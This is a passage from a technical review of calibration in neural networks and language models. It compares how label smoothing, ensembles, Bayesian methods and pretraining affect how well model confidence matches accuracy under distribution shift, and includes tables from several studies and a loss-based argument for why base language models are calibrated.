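| Ordinary | 6.54 | 18.25 | 6.72 | 25.42 |
| Label smoothing | 3.83 | 18.69 | 4.98 | 21.82 |
| Focal loss | 4.34 | 16.26 | 5.47 | 19.49 |
| Mixup | 6.16 | 17.85 | 6.14 | 23.78 |
| IB-EDL | 2.53 | 11.14 | 3.17 | 16.05 |
| EUA-Cal | 1.67 | 9.25 | 2.50 | 12.48 |

Here label smoothing improved calibration on familiar questions, probably because Llama 3 was already 6.5 points overconfident on them, whereas RoBERTa was only about 2 points overconfident on its familiar data. But smoothing lowered Llama 3's mean confidence on CommonsenseQA by only about 3 points, far too little to correct a 25-point error. Label smoothing also had little effect in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), where it lowered the ECE of a preference-trained Llama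 3.1 model on ARC-Challenge from 12.1% to 10.1%, while temperature scaling lowered it to 6.8%.

In a ResNet, a ViT and Llama 3, Xie and colleagues found that ECE on held-out familiar examples reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy barely improved. Their method, EUA-Cal, therefore saves the model near that minimum, restarts training, and penalises predictions that move away from the saved copy's probabilities. A second penalty does the same for probabilities based on how close an example's early features lie to the average features of each label. Using a later, more accurate copy as the reference raised ECE on familiar ARC-Challenge questions from 3.6% to 9.7%.

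Like joint training, EUA-Cal uses an earlier state of the model to restrain its confidence. With EUA-Cal, Llama 3's mean confidence fell from about 94% on ARC-Easy to 86% on CommonsenseQA. Confidence followed accuracy more closely than it did with the ordinary loss, but accuracy still fell more than twice as far.

The choice of loss affects calibration even when the pretrained features stay fixed. *Choosing Training-Time Calibration Objectives for Frozen Foundation-Model Features* compared losses for linear probing in 15 combinations of dataset and image network and found that no single loss was best. When CLIP's calibration improved, it was because the loss directly penalised the gap between confidence and accuracy. With DINOv2, specialised losses added little reliable benefit beyond temperature scaling. Convolutional networks pretrained on images similar to the task's did best with losses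 that reweight examples by the model's confidence.

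## Ensembles and Bayesian methods on top of pretrained models

Instead of changing how one model is fine-tuned, a developer can train several models for the same task and average their predicted probabilities. The members of such a deep ensemble usually share an architecture and training data. They differ because each starts from different random weights and sees the training examples in a different order. For an input x and a label y, an ensemble of M networks predicts

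$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x).$$

Suppose two networks give a photograph a 90% probability of showing a cat and 10% of showing a dog, while a third gives the reverse. Each network is 90% confident in its own answer, but the ensemble answers "cat" with a confidence of only 63%. If all three had answered "cat" with 90% confidence, the average would have stayed at 90%. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members:

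$$\max_y \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m(y \mid x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \max_y p_m(y \mid x).$$

When an ensemble averages its members' predicted probabilities, its confidence equals their average confidence only if every member ranks the same label first. Otherwise, the ensemble is less confident than its members are on average. If members choose different labels more often on shifted data, the ensemble loses more confidence there.

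Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members can only lower mean confidence, and it usually raises accuracy. It therefore improves calibration when the members are overconfident but can harm it when they are already well calibrated or underconfident.

### Bayesian versions of the average

A Bayesian neural network treats its weights θ as uncertain. It averages predictions over the posterior, a probability distribution that favours weights which fit the training data D:

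$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s).$$

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so practical methods differ in how they obtain the S sets of weights:

- Variational inference learns a mean and a spread for each weight during training, then samples from those ranges.
- The Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of a finished network. The distribution is narrow in directions where the training loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is flat.
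- SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian, unrelated to the SWAG dataset) saves the weights repeatedly late in training and fits a bell-shaped distribution to the saved copies.
- Monte Carlo dropout makes each of the S passes with dropout still switched on.

Developers often apply variational inference and the Laplace approximation to the output layer alone, which takes much less computation than applying them to the whole network. They can also build an ensemble of Bayesian networks.

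### The gain without pretraining

Ensembles did best in most of the experiments by Ovadia and colleagues, who trained all their networks from scratch. On corrupted images, dropout came next, ahead of temperature scaling. Bayesian methods applied only to the last layer did worse than an uncorrected network. Variational inference over more of the network did very well on shifted handwritten digits but was hard to make work on ImageNet and on text. Ensembles kept improving as networks were added, up to 50, but five gave most of the benefit.

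The same study trained an LSTM to sort newsgroup messages into ten topics, then gave it messages on ten other topics. Only the ensemble consistently spread its probabilities more widely on the new topics. On the advertising data, the ensemble had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout did better when more than 60% of the entries were random.

Seligmann and colleagues later tested newer methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, again with networks trained from scratch. They report signed ECE, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the mean confidence. The table compares results on ordinary images with results on the most severely corrupted ones.

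| Method | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.5 → 68.9 | 97.0 → 90.6 | 4.5 → 21.7 |
| Ensemble | 94.4 → 73.3 | 94.1 → 80.8 | 1.0 → 7.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7 → 62.9 | 92.0 → 77.0 | 0.8 → 14.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 92.4 → 69.0 | 96.4 → 89.3 | 4.0 → 20.3 |
| SWAG | 92.1 → 69.6 | 87.9 → 70.8 | 4.2 → 1.8 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 94.0 → 72.8 | 84.1 → 64.6 | 9.9 → 8.2 |

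The ensemble was 3 points less confident than the single network on ordinary images and 10 points less confident on corrupted ones. Its members therefore disagreed more under shift, and its confidence followed accuracy more closely. But the ensemble's confidence still fell by 13 points while its accuracy fell by 21.

SWAG had the lowest ECE under severe corruption, partly because it started out underconfident. Averaging several SWAG networks improved accuracy but increased underconfidence, and the average had a higher ECE than a single SWAG network at both corruption levels.

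### Large gains for images, almost none for text

Pretraining already lowers calibration error, so ensembles might have less to correct. Seligmann and colleagues tested this on the WILDS collection with fine-tuned image networks and DistilBERT, a small pretrained text transformer. Each ensemble had four or five members. The table shows results on shifted data, with the single network first and the ensemble second.

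| Task | Network | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new cameras | ResNet-50 | 70.8 → 75.2 | 84.8 → 76.7 | 14.0 → 1.9 |
| Land use, other years | DenseNet-121 | 51.8 → 56.9 | 87.1 → 69.7 | 35.3 → 12.8 |
| Treatments applied to cells, new batches | ResNet-50 | 8.3 → 12.2 | 34.5 → 18.3 | 26.2 → 7.1 |
| Toxic comments, least accurate group | DistilBERT | 42.0 → 41.9 | 77.3 → 76.8 | 35.3 → 34.9 |
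| Star ratings, new reviewers | DistilBERT | 65.5 → 65.9 | 72.2 → 71.7 | 6.7 → 5.8 |

(These figures are averages over several runs. The paper's reliability diagram for a single network on the animal photographs, which supplied the earlier example of signed ECE, gives an ECE of only 4.63%.)

On the three image tasks, ensembling cut ECE by 64% to 86%, so pretraining had clearly left a lot of room for better calibration. Higher accuracy accounted for 4 or 5 points of the reduction on each task, and lower confidence accounted for the other 8 to 17. On the two text tasks, mean confidence fell by only half a point and accuracy hardly changed.

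Much of the calibration gain from ensembling on images may have little to do with shift. In the cell experiment, ensembling also reduced ECE on familiar batches, from 23.2% to 6.6%. Moving to new batches added 3.0 points to the single network's ECE and 0.5 to the ensemble's. The ensemble's calibration therefore worsened less under shift, but most of its advantage was already present on familiar batches.

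Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so Seligmann and colleagues caution that ensembles may fail only with this architecture. Results from other text models make that less likely. Xiao and colleagues tested five-member ensembles of each of their pretrained text models and also found them less effective than earlier work on networks without pretraining had suggested.

### Do the members start too close together?

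Both teams suspect that the members of a text ensemble are too similar because they all start from the same pretrained weights. Seligmann and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leads them to nearly the same solution. The confidence figures are evidence of the similarity but not of its cause. Averaging barely lowered DistilBERT's confidence, so its members must nearly always have predicted the same label.

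But shared starting weights can't be the whole explanation. The members of each image ensemble also started from the same pretrained weights, apart from a new random output layer, and their predictions still differed enough to lower the ensemble's confidence by 8 to 17 points. The *Model soups* test is further evidence, since averaging predictions improved calibration there too.

The number of training steps doesn't explain the difference either, since the animal classifiers trained for 97,000 steps and the toxic-comment classifiers for 84,000. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, is a more plausible cause. It was three to ten times higher for the image networks than for DistilBERT, so the text models may have moved less from their common starting point. The experiments didn't vary the learning rate to test this.

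Pushing the members apart is not enough to improve calibration. Seligmann and colleagues also tried Stein variational gradient descent, which trains several networks together and adds a force that keeps their weights apart. On the animal photographs its ECE was 14.6%, no better than a single network's. They think the force drove the networks away from the good pretrained weights.

Ensemble members may also share some errors regardless of their starting weights. On the toxic-comment task, which has two labels, DistilBERT was only 42% accurate on the group where it did worst. That is worse than guessing, which suggests that the training data contains a misleading association. If all the networks learn that association, they will make the same mistakes, and averaging their predictions can't remove them.

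A direct test would compare text ensembles whose members start from one pretrained model with ensembles that combine, say, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

### Ensembles from different pretrained encoders

Roschewitz and colleagues tried the second kind of ensemble with images. They fine-tuned classifiers from different foundation models, drew random groups of three, and averaged each group's predictions. These ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever confidence correction they received. They were also far better calibrated than ensembles of networks trained from scratch, and gave the best results in the study.

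The experiment shows that ensembling still helps after very broad pretraining. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using different encoders, because it included no single-encoder ensembles for comparison. The WILDS results suggest that such ensembles would have helped too.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that temperature scaling each ensemble member before averaging gave consistently lower ECE on shifted data than scaling after averaging. On in-distribution data, scaling after averaging was better in five of the eight tasks.

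The limit on an ensemble's confidence may explain this. Temperature scaling makes each member well calibrated on familiar data, and averaging their predictions then lowers confidence further. The ensemble ends up somewhat underconfident on familiar data, which offsets the overconfidence that a shift usually brings. Applying temperature scaling after averaging instead removes that underconfidence.

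In the study, adding unrelated texture images to the data used for temperature scaling improved the calibration of single classifiers under shift, but it often made the calibration of ensembles worse on both shifted and familiar data. The same reasoning may explain this difference, because the textures already lower confidence and averaging may then lower it too far. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging.

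### Bayesian methods for text models

Bayesian alternatives matter more for DistilBERT because ensembles helped it so little. Seligmann and colleagues list SWAG among the best-calibrated methods for fine-tuned text transformers, but their detailed results are less clear.

| Method | Toxic comments, least accurate group: accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Toxic comments, all groups: ECE (%) | Star ratings: accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
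|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 42.0 | 35.3 | 1.2 | 65.5 | 6.7 |
| Ensemble | 41.9 | 34.9 | 1.0 | 65.9 | 5.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 32.6 | 41.7 | 0.7 | 65.7 | 2.0 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 42.4 | 34.8 | 1.1 | 65.4 | 6.7 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 53.7 | 36.2 | 5.6 | 69.5 | 15.4 |
| SWAG | 44.8 | 19.7 | 15.2 | 63.9 | 3.2 |

SWAG nearly halved the calibration error in the least accurate group, but its ECE averaged over all groups was more than ten times the single network's, and all of that error was underconfidence. SWAG lowered confidence everywhere, but less where the model was most often wrong. Mean confidence fell by 14 points in the least accurate group and by 20 points overall. On star ratings, Monte Carlo dropout had a lower ECE than SWAG and slightly higher accuracy.

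Last-layer variational inference made DistilBERT much more accurate on the difficult group of comments and on the star ratings, but no better calibrated. On the ratings, its mean confidence was 85%, while its accuracy was only 69.5%. The best method for a text model depends on whether the developer cares more about accuracy or calibration.

Xiao and colleagues compared four methods on the same three text tasks and shifts they used to test model size. Temperature scaling, fitted on familiar data, reduced ECE the most. Monte Carlo dropout came second and ensembles third, while last-layer variational inference raised ECE. The improvements were generally larger on shifted data. Ensembles also reduced the number of wrong answers, which temperature scaling can't do.

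This ranking differs from the one in Ovadia and colleagues, who found temperature scaling clearly worse than ensembles under strong shift. If the members of a text ensemble almost always agree, averaging their predictions loses its main advantage, and a single temperature that lowers confidence on every input can easily do better.

The evidence on the Laplace approximation conflicts. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) applied it to the last layer of networks on five WILDS tasks, including both DistilBERT tasks. The resulting networks were much better calibrated than the uncorrected ones, and competitive with temperature scaling and ensembles, especially under shift. In experiments by Seligmann and colleagues, the method had almost no effect on text. On the land-use images, it lowered accuracy from 51.8% to 37.1% and raised ECE from 35.3% to 44.9%.

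The two teams started from different trained networks, which Seligmann and colleagues consider the most likely reason their results differ. The teams also computed the average differently. Daxberger and colleagues recommend a formula instead of random sampling, whereas Seligmann and colleagues sampled ten sets of weights. Too few samples can't be the main problem, because even with 1,000, land-use accuracy in the worst region rose only to 24.3%, well below the uncorrected network's 31.0%.

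Another result from Daxberger and colleagues shows that a method can lower confidence on unfamiliar data without making the model much better at distinguishing it from familiar data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images from other datasets. Mean confidence on these images was 76.1% for a single network, 65.4% for an ensemble and 55.7% for the version of Laplace that was most robust to shift. They also measured how often an unfamiliar image received lower confidence than a familiar one. The ensemble raised this rate from 92.1% to 94.0%, but Laplace raised it only to 92.4% because it had lowered confidence on familiar images too.

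### One larger model instead of an ensemble

An ensemble has several times as many weights as one of its members, so a fair comparison should include a larger single network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that such a network can provide the same benefits. They accept that ensembles beat their own members. For the version of the Brier score that covers all the labels, this follows from an exact equation:

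$$\text{Brier}_{\text{ensemble}} = \text{average Brier}_{\text{members}} - \text{disagreement}.$$

Disagreement here is the variance of the members' probabilities for each label, summed over the labels. In the three-network example, if the photograph shows a cat, the members' average score is 0.553 and their disagreement is 0.284, so the ensemble's score is 0.553 − 0.284 = 0.269. No such equation holds for ECE, and averaging the members' probabilities can make it worse.

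Abe and colleagues first tested whether disagreement between an ensemble's members helps detect unfamiliar data beyond what the members' own uncertainty reveals. They split the ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members and the disagreement between them. Disagreement was higher on shifted images, as other researchers had found. But it was almost the same on familiar and shifted images when the members were equally uncertain about both. Disagreement rose under shift because the individual networks became less certain, so measuring it added little to measuring their average uncertainty.

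The study then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that performed equally well. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a rebuilt version of its test set. They improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images, with a correlation between their gains of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones.

Across a larger set of networks, ensembles followed the same trend as single models. An ensemble's accuracy, Brier score, log-likelihood and squared calibration error on shifted images were about what its results on familiar images predicted. ECE could not be used for this test, because a single model's ECE on familiar images was a poor predictor of its ECE on shifted ones. Combining four different architectures of similar accuracy also gave no extra robustness.

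This last result is compatible with the success Roschewitz and colleagues had with mixed encoders, because the two studies used different standards. Roschewitz and colleagues compared ensembles with their own members, while Abe and colleagues compared them with single models that did equally well on familiar data. A mixed ensemble could easily outperform its members without outperforming a single model that matches it on familiar data.

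The results of Ovadia and colleagues pose a more serious conflict. Their networks with twice as many filters were no better under medium to strong shift, so size alone is clearly not enough. Abe and colleagues' argument applies to a larger network that already matches the ensemble on familiar data, and they acknowledge that training one is not always straightforward.

Their study covered image networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Pretraining could strengthen their case, because size improves calibration under shift mainly in pretrained models. A developer can also download a larger pretrained model instead of training one. The missing evidence is a comparison between an ensemble of small pretrained models and one large pretrained model that uses the same amount of compute.

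### What the gains cost

The compute and storage an ensemble needs grow in proportion to its size, since each member must be trained and stored separately and run on every input. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) cites the original work on deep ensembles, in which five members were much better than one and more than ten added little. The training times in the next table come from the WILDS classification tasks of Seligmann and colleagues, except for temperature scaling, which they did not time.

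| Method | Training time, relative to one network | Work for each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | about 1 | one pass |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1.0 | one pass, output layer repeated if sampling |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.0 | one pass per sample |
| SWAG | 1.0 to 1.5 | one pass per sample |
| Last-layer variational inference | 1.6 to 3.7 | one pass, output layer repeated |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | five passes |

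Methods that need little compute to train can still be slow to make predictions. In tests by Daxberger and colleagues, SWAG with the 30 samples its developers recommend took more than ten times as long to predict as a single network, which is longer than an ensemble of five networks takes.

For fine-tuned image networks, using five times the compute can be worthwhile. It reduced ECE on the land-use images by 22.5 points and raised accuracy by 5 points, but it reduced ECE on the star ratings by less than one point. Temperature scaling is therefore the better first choice for text classifiers, and Monte Carlo dropout is worth trying if the system can run several passes per prediction.

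Even storing five fully fine-tuned copies of a large language model may be impractical. LoRA reduces the storage needed because ensemble members can share the frozen pretrained weights and store only their small corrections. At the rank of 8 used in the earlier RoBERTa example, five corrections add about 10% to the size of each weight matrix they modify. Bayesian versions of LoRA save storage in a similar way by treating only the small correction matrices as uncertain.

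Both approaches still need repeated passes when they average over several sets of weights. LoRA members also start from the same pretrained features, so they could agree as closely as the DistilBERT ensembles did. A developer can check this with little compute by fine-tuning two members and counting how often they predict different labels on unlabelled examples of the new data. If the labels almost never differ, averaging the members will leave confidence almost unchanged.

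## Why base language models are calibrated, and on which data

A base language model can answer questions without fine-tuning, so its confidence comes from pretraining. That confidence is often well calibrated, even though pretraining only teaches the model to predict text. The leading explanation is that calibration errors make the predictions worse, so training tends to remove those that are easy to correct. This explanation applies only to data that resemble a sizeable part of the pretraining text.

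### Early results on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. Each prompt labelled the possible answers with letters, and the probability the model gave each letter served as its confidence in that answer. On BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, larger models were almost always better calibrated, as they were on MMLU in the Pythia experiments. Adding five worked examples to the prompt also improved calibration. Accuracy rose with model size, but the BIG-Bench tasks with higher accuracy did not have noticeably lower ECE.

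Calibration depended heavily on the format of the question. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen answer instead of its letter, and much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't fix this. Choosing it requires judging whether each of the other answers is right, while ordinary options only have to be compared.

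*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that a newer base model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was also well calibrated on MMLU.

### Confidence in a meaning

Open questions, unlike multiple-choice ones, let a model word the same answer in many ways. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a longer sentence, so the probability of that answer is split among many strings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, deals with this by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, it is 70%. The model counts as right if the largest group matches the correct answer.

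In symbols, let p(z | x) be the probability that the model writes the string z in reply to the question x, and let B(z) be the group that z belongs to. The probability of group k is

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities, π_x(k\*), where k\* is the top group. Sampling 50 answers gives an estimate of it.

### How a calibration error raises the training loss

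Pretraining minimises the negative log-likelihood of text. Suppose that whenever a model has 70% confidence in its top group of strings, that group is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every string in the top group by 6/7 and that of every other string by 4/3 would give the top group a probability of 60% and the rest 40%.

On the 60% of questions where the top group is right, the penalty rises by ln(7/6), or 0.154. On the other 40%, it falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288. The average change is

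$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 \approx -0.023.$$

Correcting some kinds of miscalibration would improve a model's predictions even if it learned no new facts and couldn't identify which of its answers were wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement, so a well-trained base model should have little of this miscalibration left.

They consider all adjustments that depend only on the confidence c. Each one multiplies the probability of every string in the top group by $e^{\tau(c)}$, where τ(c) lies between −1 and 1, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the example, τ(0.7) is about −0.44. Write $p^{\tau}$ for the adjusted model and y for the correct answer. Their theorem states that these two conditions are equivalent:

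$$P\bigl(B(y) = k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*) = c\bigr) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

$$E\bigl[-\log p(y \mid x)\bigr] \le E\bigl[-\log p^{\tau}(y \mid x)\bigr] \quad \text{for every } \tau$$

The first condition is perfect calibration. The second is local loss optimality, which means no adjustment of this kind lowers the average loss. In the proof, a small increase in τ at one confidence level changes the loss at a rate proportional to the confidence minus the accuracy at that level, so the rate is zero only when the two are equal. The loss is a convex function of the adjustment, so it is at its minimum when the rate is zero.

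A more general version covers models that are only nearly calibrated. If a somewhat wider range of adjustments could lower the loss by at most G, the calibration error (CE) satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{CE}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{4}\,G \le \text{CE}.$$

With an error of 10 percentage points, an improvement of at least 0.02 is therefore possible, close to the 0.023 in the example. With an error of 2 points, an improvement of only 0.0008 is guaranteed to be available, and training could easily fail to find it. By this argument, base models should have small calibration errors rather than perfect calibration.

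*Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes a similar argument with a simpler adjustment, which rescales every string whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold. The paper also explains why a calibrated base model still states falsehoods. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

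### Which steps are proved

Only the equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality has a full proof. It extends earlier work, including *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), which gave upper and lower bounds on a predictor's calibration error in terms of how much simple changes to its outputs could lower its loss.

This explanation assumes that pretraining finds every easily learned improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a partial result in support of this assumption. If small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then applying them would do little to reduce the loss of the network that already has the lowest loss among slightly larger ones. But training may not find that network. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) proves a guarantee for an actual training objective, but for two-class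 predictors, which are far simpler than language models.

It is also unproved which adjustments a language model can learn easily. The adjustments apply to whole answers, while the model writes one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the model can carry out an adjustment by multiplying the probability of each possible next token by

$$1 + \bigl(e^{\tau(c)} - 1\bigr)\,g$$

and rescaling. Here g is the probability that an answer continuing with that token will end up in the top group.

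In the Paris example, $e^{\tau(0.7)}$ is about 0.64. If the answer starts with "Paris", g is 1 and the factor is 0.64. If it starts with "Rome", g is 0 and the factor is 1. "It's" could lead to any city, so g is still 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. Rescaling divides all three factors by 0.75, which gives 6/7 for "Paris", 4/3 for "Rome" and 1 for "It's". The model therefore keeps the probability of "It's" the same and makes the correction when it names the city.

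This proof shows that a small addition to the network could make the correction if the network can already estimate g. It doesn't show that training would find that addition. To estimate g, the model must predict the meaning of its own answer before writing it. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France but not for a long calculation, where the model can't predict its answer until it has worked through the steps.

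The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It gives no reason to expect good calibration when they reason step by step, or after post-training with a different kind of loss.

### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition problems), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five worked examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. Another language model helped group the answers by meaning. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that does not use separate bins.

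| Model | Way of answering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Short answer or sentence | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Step by step | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Short answer or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained | Step by step | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated whatever their size, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, larger models were better calibrated, possibly because small models have trouble with the lettered format. Grouping answers by meaning avoids that format.

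The same base models were well calibrated on the same math problems when they answered immediately, so the math itself didn't cause their underconfidence with step-by-step reasoning. That underconfidence comes partly from how the study measured accuracy. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the correct answer and the other 20 give various wrong answers, the confidence is 60%, but the most common answer is correct. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always correct, even when it came from a modest share of the attempts.

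A closer comparison used three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example conversations, and a version that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the answers that people or other models preferred. The first two were better calibrated than the third, which was substantially miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO does not. But the comparison covers only one line of models, and DPO also introduced new training data.

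The team also tested directly whether calibration depends on a model's ability to predict its own answers. For five sizes of Qwen2.5 and all three ways of answering, they trained a small LoRA correction to predict the distribution of the base model's final answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone. Where the correction did this well, the base model was also well calibrated. Prediction and calibration were both poor for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model answering in sentences. There were only 15 cases, so the link may mostly reflect the difference between reasoning and answering directly. The test is still attractive because it could be run on new questions before anyone has labelled them.

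The same theory may also explain why image classifiers are less consistently calibrated. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about the error rate and often continue training while the loss on held-out images rises, as it did in the run that Guo and colleagues described.

### What counts as a shift for a model trained on the web

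The theorem guarantees calibration only on data where the loss is optimal. No model is pretrained on GSM8K alone, so Nakkiran and colleagues also assume that the loss will be close to optimal on a given kind of question if such questions make up a reasonably large part of the pretraining data and the model can recognise them.

The size of that part matters because training puts little pressure on a model to correct its confidence on rare material. Suppose a model is 10 points overconfident on a kind of question that makes up 1% of its training data, and about 0.1 points underconfident on the rest. Its average confidence then equals its overall accuracy. Correcting its confidence on the rare questions would lower the average loss by only about 0.0002, one hundredth of the reduction from correcting the same error across all the data.

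Data that is out-of-distribution for a fine-tuned classifier may not be for a base model. Tweets are a shift for a classifier fine-tuned on Quora questions, but a base model whose pretraining data covers much of the web was probably trained on plenty of both. For a base model, the shift depends on how rare something was in pretraining, which is different from how hard it is. SimpleQA contains questions chosen because they were difficult for GPT models, yet base models were calibrated on it. A model can learn to spread its probability over many answers when a fact is obscure.

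A common misconception may appear on the web more often than its correction, so a model that matches the web will be confidently wrong about it. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore exclude TruthfulQA, which tests such misconceptions, from their predictions. However, Kadavath and colleagues found their large base models well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the answer options were labeled with letters.

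**Rare languages.** Translated questions give the clearest test because the subject matter stays the same while the amount of pretraining text falls. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) tested three base models on GlobalMMLU, which has the same four-option questions in 42 languages. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then ECE.

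| Language | Gemma 2, 2 billion (%) | Mistral, 7 billion (%) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.1, 3.2 | 57.6, 2.2 | 60.3, 2.0 |
| German | 36.7, 4.4 | 44.5, 2.2 | 51.5, 2.2 |
| Arabic | 32.9, 5.5 | 30.5, 6.0 | 45.3, 2.5 |
| Bengali | 30.1, 6.9 | 27.7, 7.0 | 37.5, 2.7 |
| Amharic | 26.8, 7.1 | 25.6, 7.2 | 29.2, 5.5 |

ECE was higher in the rarer languages, but the increases were small compared with the drops in accuracy. Llama's accuracy was 31 points lower in Amharic than in English, while its ECE was only 3.5 points higher. Because the gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed ECE, Llama's mean confidence must have been at least 23 points lower too. In Bengali, Llama was almost as well calibrated as in English despite being 23 points less accurate. The Amharic results are weaker evidence of calibration because all three models were close to the 25%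 accuracy expected from guessing, where a model can have a low ECE without knowing the answers, as Pythia did on MMLU.

Two of the same three models, Mistral and Llama, were less well calibrated on MMLU-ProX, which has harder questions with up to ten options. Averaged over 29 languages, ECE was 15.0% for Mistral and 14.3% for Llama, compared with averages of 4.1% and 2.3% on GlobalMMLU. Gemma's average was 4.0% on MMLU-ProX and 5.1% on GlobalMMLU. The type of question therefore mattered more than the language for Mistral and Llama. Huang and colleagues measured confidence by how well the model predicted the text of each option, so differences in wording may also have affected the results.

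Other multilingual studies also report that confidence falls too little outside English, though they don't isolate base models. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) found that accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points and confidence by 1.8. The two fell equally on reasoning questions, but on knowledge questions confidence fell about half as much as accuracy. The study also set a confidence threshold for each model above which its English answers were 95% accurate. In Tamil, answers above that threshold were only 90% accurate, which is twice the error rate. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier work that found worse calibration in languages with little training text and in languages very different from English.

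*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports far larger calibration errors on translated MMLU questions in low-resource languages, including an ECE of 38.8% for Mistral and 30.0% for Phi. But Mistral answered only 14.6% correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. Missing knowledge alone would not produce such a low score, so trouble with the answer format may explain part of the calibration error.

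**Events after the training cutoff.** There is good evidence that language models are less accurate on events after their training cutoff, but little evidence about their calibration. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) cites studies in which models did worse on text written after their training data ended. A model's knowledge ends at different times for different sources, so there is no single cutoff date. The size of the decline depends on how researchers built the test.

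The loss argument suggests that a base model should be better calibrated on questions about unfamiliar names than on questions whose answers have changed since training. A question about an unfamiliar name resembles the many obscure questions in the training data, so the model may spread its probability over many answers. A question about who holds an office looks familiar, and nearly all the relevant training text may give the same answer. In that case, if someone new has taken office since the training cutoff, the model will be confident and wrong. Testing this would require comparing base models' confidence and accuracy on questions dated before and after the cutoff.

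The four question sets that Nakkiran and colleagues used are all public, and GSM8K has been available since 2021, so some of the newer models may have seen the questions and answers during pretraining. If so, those models were tested on their training data, where the theory most clearly applies. The worked examples in each prompt came from the same question sets, which also made the task more familiar. A stronger test would use newly written private questions, with and without worked examples.

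### Training a model to predict what it can answer

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a different kind of confidence transfers to new tasks. They trained their 52-billion-parameter model to estimate, before answering, the probability that it would answer a question correctly. The model wrote 30 answers to each trivia question, and the share that were correct was the training target. Its estimates were very well calibrated on new trivia questions.

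They then applied it to arithmetic, predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), Python programming and GSM8K. They also trained a second version on trivia and all of these tasks except GSM8K. In the table, the ranking rate is how often a question the model can usually answer gets a higher estimate than one it usually can't. Random estimates would give 50%.

| Questions | Ranking rate, trivia training (%) | Ranking rate, four tasks (%) | Brier score, trivia training | Brier score, four tasks |
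|---|---|---|---|---|
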